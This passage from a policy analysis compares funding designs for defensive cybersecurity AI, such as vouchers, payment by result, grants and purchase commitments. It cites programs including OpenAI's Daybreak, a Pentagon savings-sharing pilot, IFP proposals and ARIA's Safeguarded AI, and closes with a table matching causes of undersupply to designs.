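A voucher gives the money to the hospital instead of the developer. If the developer can raise its price by the voucher's full $75,000, it receives the same income as under a per-buyer payment. If competitors hold the price down, the hospital keeps the benefit and the developer gains only extra customers. Vouchers therefore work best when suitable tools already exist and buyers cannot afford them.

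OpenAI made the largest offer of this kind in September 2026. Its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidized access to OpenAI's security models and tools, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI is working with MS-ISAC to reach public bodies. OpenAI has published no results showing how much of the subsidy poor organizations can use.

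Utilities are likely to be held back by a shortage of staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI's program should help utilities review old code, find flaws and test patches, but services and training do not solve all of infrastructure's decades-old problems. A utility with one technician might learn of 500 flaws and fix five. A voucher for a contractor's time would help that utility more than one of equal value for AI usage.

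Recipients can spend these subsidies only on OpenAI's products. When the subsidy ends, a utility that has built its procedures around Daybreak will have to pay full price or make a difficult switch. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy institute, proposes a broader version. AI companies would together provide at least $1 billion a year of free or cheap AI for five years, for use in any product accredited by a federal agency. IFP notes that this would cost the companies well under $1 billion a year because they sell AI usage at a profit. OpenAI's pledge presumably also costs it well under the stated amount.

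### Payment by result

NASA has the best-known success with paying only for results. In the mid-2000s it awarded Kistler Aerospace a contract to supply the International Space Station, then withdrew it after legal challenges. NASA replaced the contract with an open competition that paid companies fixed sums as they reached agreed development milestones. Clancy and colleagues credit the change with letting SpaceX and other new firms into the business. SpaceX also had private investors, and milestones such as test flights are easy to verify.

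In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI office tried tying payment to savings. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) describes an other transaction agreement, worth up to $100 million in its first year, with Red Cell Partners, a firm that starts and funds technology companies. Red Cell pays the initial costs, and its companies earn money only if they prove they cut the Pentagon's spending. A spokesperson gave the hypothetical example of an AI agent for audits that lets the Air Force cancel consulting contracts, with the developer keeping a percentage of the savings. The agreement is too new to have results.

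The arrangement suits consulting bills because both sides can see the bill shrink, but a prevented breach leaves no such record. Suppose the earlier hospital, with its 40 percent chance of a breach, followed the Pentagon's model and paid a supplier for every year without one. A supplier whose tool did nothing would still be paid 60 percent of the time. If the tool halved the risk, the supplier would be paid 80 percent of the time, but three quarters of those payments would be for years that would have had no breach anyway.

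Paying a company a share of the savings can also weaken security, because it gives the company a reason to cut security staff and software. A better contract would pay for work that the hospital can measure and that makes breaches less likely, such as installing critical patches within two weeks. The contract should count only patches for flaws that attackers are likely to use, because otherwise the supplier will install the easy patches first.

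### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most proposals to fund defensive AI rely on grants. IFP's *Operation Patchlight*, published in August 2025, asked for $2.4 billion over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would pay organizations to find and fix flaws in open-source code, with spending rising from $100 million in the rest of 2025 to $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would fund quick grants to developers of tools for infrastructure defenders. IFP later listed the proposals from the same collection that had attracted money or draft legislation, and the list did not include Patchlight.

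A cheaper proposal from the same collection, *The Great Refactor* by Bradley and Sastry, has made some progress. It asked the government for $100 million to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030 into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Bradley has since won grants from IFP and others to explore starting a nonprofit to do this, though these fall far short of the federal funding the paper sought. The proposed budget of $1 per line would be realistic only if AI did nearly all the work.

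Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, proposed a larger version in 2026. Her $1 billion fund, financed mainly by AI companies, would test a billion lines of critical code, strengthen the riskiest 250 million and modernize at least 100 million by the end of 2028. In industry reactions collected by the security company ReversingLabs, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs supported the idea and pointed out that Anthropic had committed $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing but only $4 million to fixing open-source flaws. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck feared a cycle in which AI produces doubtful findings and then writes patches that add new flaws. Shimel (2026) argues in *Let’s Coordinate Before We Raise Another Billion Dollars* that the many existing efforts need coordination first. The growing backlog of unpatched flaws supports Calderone's view, and Lewis's worry is a good reason to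 spend part of the fund on human reviewers.

ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, opened a £20 million call in May 2026 for software with machine-checked security proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) sets out grants of about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for three to six teams, and £2 million to £3 million for an independent team that attacks their work. To keep up with changing software, the teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one week under attack and one week to choose a harder target. ARIA also helps teams find users and may add money for deployment.

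ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026 and was still accepting applications in quarterly batches, with a cut-off on October 31, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA has published no results yet.

Other plans don't specify an amount of money. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, the Commission promised a pilot by the end of 2026 that would pair sponsors with the maintainers of critical open-source projects and use AI to speed up patching. Sponsorship is voluntary, so it depends on companies paying for something that also benefits their competitors. In the United States, IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* calls for a federal strategy to get strong cyber models to agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators at a reasonable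 cost.

Purchase commitments are largely missing from work on defensive tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them among the incentives governments could use to encourage protection against AI risks. Britain has announced commitments for AI hardware and low-carbon concrete, according to the Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?*. The center has designed $10 billion to $12 billion of commitments and prizes for pandemics, global health, US health costs and climate, but none for cybersecurity. It says commitments are scarce in general because they are expensive, take time to design and lack institutions to run them. For security tools, another reason is probably that it is hard to write a standard that lasts.

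### Which design fits which cause

The table matches each cause of undersupply to the design that addresses it most directly. The last column lists each design's weakness, which a funder would have to plan for.

| Cause of undersupply | Design that addresses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Losses fall on people who don't buy the tool | Payment per adopting buyer, renewed each year after a new test | The standard goes out of date |
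| Nobody owns the software, so nobody buys protection for it | Grants for patches and proofs, or repeated prizes | The money ends but the maintenance doesn't |
| Buyers cannot judge quality | Pooled testing, with each member free to choose among approved tools | Large buyers stay out, or everyone picks the same tool |
| Buyers have no money | Vouchers that cover staff time as well as software | The subsidy ends, and recipients depend on one supplier |
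| A large buyer can force the price down after development | Guaranteed follow-on contract at a price fixed in advance | The buyer may have to accept a poor product |
| Officials don't know which tools are possible | Open call reserved for defensive tools | Winners find no customers |
| The same engineers can earn more from offensive tools | A larger payment on success ($30 million instead of $13.3 million in the example) | The payment must rise whenever the Pentagon pays more |
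| Patches wait for someone to install them | Payment by result for fast installation of the patches that matter most | Suppliers do the easy work first |
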